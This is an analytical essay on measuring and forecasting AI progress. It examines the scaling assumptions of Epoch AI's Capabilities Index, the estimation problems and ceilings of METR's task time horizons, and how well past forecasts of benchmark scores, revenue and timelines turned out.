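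Individual scores are less exact than they look in a table of records. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, a range equal to about half a year of progress. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but by November it had 169.

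Lee's breakdown shows that the model that leads overall can trail in a particular field. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 on the maths benchmarks, but it was three points behind on software engineering. A forecaster who used the general index to judge automated programming would have picked the wrong leader.

### What caused the change of pace

A bend in the line doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for later months, then added another result and repeated the process. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks), two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line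 for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the analysis doesn't establish a precise growth rate. The date of the change is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 for the ECI, five months before the first reasoning model, but to October 2024 for time horizons.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, didn't speed up at all. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for its odd conditions, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated. (There was also only about a year of WeirdML scores from before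 reasoning models, so a change could have gone unnoticed.)

The index's trend also differs by company. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025, which put Anthropic in the lead. Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and November 2025, and by about 25 points a year after that.

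Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI agents helping with AI research. But nostalgebraist points out that each company sped up only once, by a factor of about two, and suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. If so, the pace should settle at its new level, whereas help from steadily improving AI agents might keep increasing it. The index alone can't yet show which explanation is right.

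METR has better evidence, because its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled drew on unreleased models. Its chart uses Anthropic's own version of the index and has a recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and also got quite a good fit with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. METR could publish hardly any of the underlying data for others to check.

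### Where the equal spacing comes from

All these rates assume that a point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Many useful scales don't have this property. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, so it puts them in the right order, but its steps are not equal. Topaz is at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, yet in laboratory measurements corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

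The ECI's steps are equal because it assumes that scores follow a logistic curve. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each count as one unit. If scores instead followed a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first rise would count for more than three times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried the straight line and found that it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, so the data give no reason to prefer either spacing.

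Even a perfect fit wouldn't settle it. Let X be e^C_m and Y be e^D_b. The formula for the score then becomes:

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

where α is still the slope of the benchmark. Every predicted score is exactly what it was before. But if C_m rises by 0.55 a year, X grows by 73% a year, so steady progress has turned into exponential progress. No benchmark result can show whether C_m or X is the true measure of capability.

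A second problem is that people design benchmarks around the models they have. If progress slowed down but the new tests contained tasks of very similar difficulty, a slightly better model would score much higher, and the fit could wrongly show faster progress. Testing some models on both old and new benchmarks helps prevent this, but only if the scores on every test follow the same basic curve, and there is no strong reason why they should.

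New tests can also change what the index measures. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out in 2024 or later, and many of these test mathematics, coding or long chains of reasoning. Companies were then training models for the same skills. Some of the 2024 acceleration may therefore come from testing models on the kind of reasoning they were trained to do.

A check by Ho and colleagues counts against a large effect of this kind. They estimated capabilities separately from tests whose results AI companies had published and from tests the companies had ignored. The first set gave capabilities only 0.12 units higher, about two and a half months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance. This is better evidence about companies favouring particular tests than about designers, who may choose similar tasks for both sets.

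### One picture with two axes

The ECI and METR's time horizons show similar trends on different scales. The ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon doubles every few months. METR also fits a logistic curve, and it measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a person needs for it. The logarithm of the time horizon therefore corresponds to C_m, and taking the exponential of the ECI gives a chart much like METR's.

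When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would be nearly five doublings, or a factor of 28. The same progress can look steady when plotted in index points and explosive when plotted in hours.

Treating the time horizon itself as the amount of capability would oddly imply that each doubling, even one from a few months of work on one model, adds as much capability as all earlier AI progress combined. A more modest explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so the exponential curve describes people as much as AI. If so, the two charts' agreement about an acceleration in 2024 is weaker confirmation than it seems, especially as both rely heavily on programming tasks.

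### What forecasters can still use

Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so these objections don't affect rankings. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the Bayesian method, which makes rankings more informative by giving the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

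A sudden change of pace also remains visible when the scale is stretched smoothly. The slopes just before and just after the change are multiplied by the same factor, so if the pace doubled on the old scale, it also doubles on the new one. Gradual acceleration is different, because a different choice of scale can create or remove it. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart with only a few noisy records a year, and a change in the mix of benchmarks at the same moment could produce a false break. A break is therefore a good reason to look at what the companies are doing, which is roughly how Ho and colleagues propose to use it.

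Claims about the size of an advance are much weaker. On the original scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.0 units and the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is about 0.6, although many people found the earlier advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 feel like a smaller step, or that their data on the oldest models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that equal distances on the scale don't represent equal amounts of progress.

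Claims about the distance to a goal have the same weakness, and the errors can be large. Naam compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 25 ECI points. At the recent rate, that is nearly two years of progress.

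Forecasters can still extrapolate the index to predict future benchmark scores, and later results will show whether they were right. To predict an event, they also need to know what score the event requires. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on the index, but Hong found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Forecasters can't tell from the index whether the models are 5 points short of that standard or 50.

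## Does measuring tasks by human working time avoid the ceiling?

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon has a familiar unit, the working time a skilled person would need for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR had noticed that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any one step. If so, a task's length should be a fair guide to how hard it is for AI, and METR found that the time experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

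Measuring tasks by human working time also seems to remove the ceiling, since there is always a longer task, while exam scores stop at 100%. METR's chart of rising horizons has become famous partly for this reason. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting the chart on X, often implying that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

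### From success rates to hours

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary average. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours rather than five. Each model attempts each task about six times, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

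METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model makes many attempts at tasks of four lengths, with these results:

| Time a person needs | Attempts that succeed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
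| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 69% | 2.25 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 36% | 0.56 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 12% | 0.14 to 1 |

When tasks get four times as long, the odds of success fall to a quarter, so β is 1 and the odds equal *h* divided by *t*. The odds are even on a task of 2 hours 15 minutes, which is the model's 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which the model has on tasks of about 34 minutes, so that is its 80% horizon.

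The two horizons can be much further apart than this. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work on its own, as people often assume. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

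The people in METR's tests also start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is something a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### The longest tasks run out

The longest tasks in a suite limit how reliable a horizon can be. If a later model solved nine of ten 4-hour tasks and seven of ten 16-hour tasks, the longest in the suite, a curve drawn through those two results would cross 50% at 38 hours. Solving six of the 16-hour tasks instead would put the model's horizon at 22 hours, and solving eight would put it at 171 hours. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at once, which makes the result steadier, but it still has no data beyond the longest task.

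Using its first suite of 170 tasks, METR found in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks behind that calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That was initially long enough to leave plenty of room for measuring progress, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

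By the end of 2025 the suite had almost no headroom left, so METR expanded it. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes the new suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how this changed the estimates. Its last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

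| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

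METR gets these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each sample. The top of the interval is around twice the estimate for the first five models, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it is 5.5 times the estimate and more than double the length of any task in the suite. The bottom of the interval moved much less, so METR could still say with some confidence that the model's horizon was above five hours, but could no longer say much about how far above. Cotra, who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated and didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

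The new tasks also changed the estimated rate of progress. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024, although both versions covered mostly the same models. For the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR had no new measurements of the oldest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

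In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. This was about fourteen months after METR introduced the measure, and a little over three months after it doubled the number of long tasks. GPQA Diamond remained useful for longer, even though its scores can't go above 100%.

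METR replaced the suite again on 20 November 2026. The full title of the announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

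Those figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, and GPT-6 Astra appeared about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different suites.

### Ten times longer every year

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year. To keep its longest tasks equally far ahead of the models, METR would have to make them ten times as long every year. A suite that goes up to 30 hours would need 300-hour tasks a year later and 3,000-hour tasks the year after that. The cost of timing people on them would rise at the same rate.

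Timing people also takes too long to be useful once tasks pass a certain length. Someone working full time would need about 3.6 months to finish a 600-hour task, and the leading models' time horizon would have doubled by then. METR could still estimate how long such tasks take instead of timing them.

Long tasks are also hard to write, because the work must not be easy to divide among people. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could finish them in an hour. Its example of a proper long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

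The meaning of the number also becomes less clear as it grows, as one of the 2025 paper's main authors explains in a list of clarifications for METR. All the tasks in the suite at that time were self-contained, while most human work lasting months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can complete a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can complete the whole project alone. METR had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a person, so it could not choose between these readings.

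The same author also sees a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything people do would have no task length at which it began to fail, so its horizon would be infinite. To reach that point, the horizon would have to pass through months, years and decades in a limited time, and the last part of the rise could be very fast. Forecasters would then get the signal late, even though the scale has no upper limit.

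### Guessing how long a long task takes

Critics object that METR hasn't measured the human time for most of its long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people successfully on only five. For the others, a researcher estimated the time, sometimes with an expert's help. Human times in the November 2026 suite are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

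METR's March 2026 analysis shows how far off such figures can be. Where several people had done the same task, 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Where a task had both an estimate and a measured time, 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. A factor of four is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the latest rate.

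Random errors like these tend to exaggerate the largest values in a list, so the tasks that METR records as longest are probably shorter than it thinks, and the strongest models get too much credit for solving them. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task times, observing how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR was very unsure of the result and couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't be the main reason for the high estimates.

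There is also an error in the other direction, because METR uses only the times of people who succeed. If someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than ten, so leaving it out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons irrelevant to the task's length. The two corrections might largely cancel out for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, though nobody has tested them together.

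METR's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon. If every task time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler's results support this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

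The defence is weaker for the recent trend, because an error that affects only long tasks would change the growth rate. There are three doublings between Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, and a working week. If the estimates at the upper end were double the true values, there would be only two doublings, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 5.4. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that an error of this kind could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that better professionals attempted the harder tasks and finished them faster, which would make those tasks look too short. Checking this would require more data from METR. Neither problem is likely to affect the seven-month trend much, because it covers tasks from a few seconds to many hours and depends much less than the 3.6-month figure on tasks that nobody has timed.

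### What the curve adds

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its own calculation. The program that fitted the curves had been penalising steep ones, which made every curve a little too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. (The 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes it. The other values in the table are from January.)

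Even with the corrected curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Such failures are extremely unlikely under the formula, so fitting them makes the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

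METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of the simplest, which gives every model the same slope, best predicted success on tasks left out of the fit.

The choice of tasks made at least as much difference. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Models could have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. Almost all of the difference came from the suite's only five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

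METR correctly responds to these objections that reasonable choices generally leave a model's estimate within its published interval, but an interval from 5 to 66 hours is wide enough to include very different estimates. Most of the alternatives also lowered the 50% horizon, so the 12-hour estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. METR is right to advise against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

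*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the more basic assumption that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. It uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate the relationship instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose nearly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

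Fithian's result implies that some of the fast growth in leading models' time horizons between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, came from crossing a range where longer tasks were hardly any harder. The result is also mildly reassuring about the later trend, because horizons kept doubling quickly beyond 30 minutes, where each doubling seems to need about the same improvement.

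Faulty tasks also put a ceiling on the reliability that a time horizon can measure. Some work is worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 99% horizon would be more useful than a 50% one. To measure it, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The audits of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam found error rates far higher than 2%.

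### Hours of programming, minutes of clicking

A time horizon applies only to the kind of task METR used to measure it. In a follow-up study of other domains, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. If the same ratio held for a model with a 12-hour software horizon, its horizon for visual computer use would be only 7 to 18 minutes. METR's clarifications also give Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

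METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, so we can express these gaps as delays. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons double every seven months in both domains, computer use is three to four years behind software. If they double every four months, it is about two years behind. A forecaster could use the software horizon to predict when programming will be automated, but might need the computer-use horizon for office work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

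Even within software, time doesn't always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded at it, even though price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. METR's author says they have no explanation for this.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work because each comes with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In a later study, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Naam criticizes forecasts based on time horizons, but he credits METR with understanding the gap between its tasks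 and real work and trying to close it.

The gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance is hard to close. As METR's author explains, companies train their models extensively on tasks that a computer can mark, so a benchmark of such tasks will overestimate real-world performance unless its designers build more realistic tasks than the companies do, with far less money. METR also chooses mostly tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in a year or two, so its selection may be biased in ways that nobody has measured.

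The November 2026 update takes a more direct approach, using tasks that depend on judgment and that a computer can't mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. That week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

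These results matter for forecasts of automated AI research because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. If judgment is improving much more slowly than programming, a week-long horizon is weak evidence of when AI could run a research project. But the models have improved on the evaluation-design task. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

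METR can't yet turn that improvement into a trend. The suite has only a few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz says such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. On a scale with only a few grades, models can go from clear failure to the pass mark in a year without producing any numbers a forecaster could have extrapolated.

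## How accurate have benchmark-based forecasts been?

Unlike METR's judgment tasks, most benchmarks produce numbers that forecasters can extrapolate. People have been predicting those numbers for years, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the predictions with the actual results.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict five benchmark scores and several real-world figures for the end of that year. Epoch AI later scored the 421 participants' answers. The participants expected fast progress, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

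Some respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained it.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
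| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores better than they predicted revenue or public concern. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, their ranges should contain the result 80% of the time. These ranges did so 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The median revenue forecast was about half the true figure, and the median forecast for public concern was about three times too high.

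The comparison somewhat favors the benchmarks, because their scores have a ceiling and revenue doesn't. SWE-Bench Verified started at 72%, and faulty questions probably limit scores to a little above 90%, so nobody could have underestimated the score by a factor of two.

The FrontierMath median was also accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median of the earlier forecasts was around 30% too low and the median of the later ones around 10% too high, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

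Out-of-date information explains part of the two largest underestimates. The survey gave the Cybench record as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Respondents forecast a 27-point rise to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved their error. The revenue baseline dated from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion from the correct baseline, but it grew 4.8 times.

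The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that models could give people without expertise much help with these weapons. Biosecurity experts also underestimated AI in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Most of them thought that AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had crossed it in early 2025.

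Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, forecasting only $17 billion. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate usefulness. An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus gave the usual belief some support. Open Philanthropy analysed the results and found that benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected, while computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators had grown more slowly.

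### Three attempts at the time horizon

METR's time horizon has attracted some of the most carefully explained forecasts, and several of the forecasters changed their minds in public.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research explained why he now expected slower progress. He had thought it plausible that a big expansion of training would produce an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, but he suspected that this pace partly reflected a one-time gain from o3. He expected them to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which would bring two-week tasks within reach around the start of 2028. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

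He reversed himself within about six months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he had watched AI agents complete software projects that would take a person months. One mistake he identified concerned software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected time horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were around 20 times as long.

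Nobody can score those probabilities before 2029, but his doubling time has already turned out too long. Starting from GPT-5, it implies a horizon of 11 to 18 hours in September 2026, depending on which METR estimate for GPT-5 is the baseline. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, was about 40 hours.

Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was just under five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, she called that forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and she now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

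The January forecast was too low, since models reached her 80th percentile almost four months before the forecast date. The March forecast may be slightly too high. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December and reach 100 in late January. That would be a good result for a forecast made so far ahead, though METR has changed its tasks since then.

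An AI model passed or came close to the median forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) even sooner, before the survey had closed. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year, telling panellists that the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 3 among the general public. On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

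### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores, most clearly in longer-range forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to what later happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had assigned 9.7%. AI reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

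General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people were much too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

The most recent review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compares 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. It finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI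 published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

Todd is equally critical of his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that the FrontierMath record would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the other panellists expected much lower scores than he did on both benchmarks.

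One of his explanations follows from the logistic curve. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it like any other two-point rise. This mistake leads forecasters to underestimate how fast a low score is about to rise.

Other forecasts, however, predicted faster progress than occurred. The SWE-Bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was seven points below the survey's median forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures included, although they had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison. The scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year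 in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Company leaders look worse when someone checks whether their predictions came true on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code. One of the five, about radiologists, came from the researcher Geoffrey Hinton rather than a company leader. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so these five are weak evidence about company leaders in general. Todd's more lenient rule is that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

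The later forecasts also weaken the case that scores are easier to predict than effects. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. That error is large, but smaller than the one most panellists made on FrontierMath. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. No single bias explains these results, because forecasters underestimated how much people would pay for AI, overestimated how much the public would worry about it, and were about right on the wider economy.

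### Whether the trend beats judgment

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

This result covers all 38 questions that had an answer by 2025, most of which were not about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules predict both well. But the simple rule of assuming no change would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks.

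Forecasters also have to choose which trend to extend. METR reported a horizon of just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late November 2025. The table extends that horizon to the end of 2026 using doubling times that METR had published by the end of January 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
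| Since 2023, first set of tasks | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 40 hours |
| Since 2024, first set of tasks | 109 days | 62 hours |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 110 hours |

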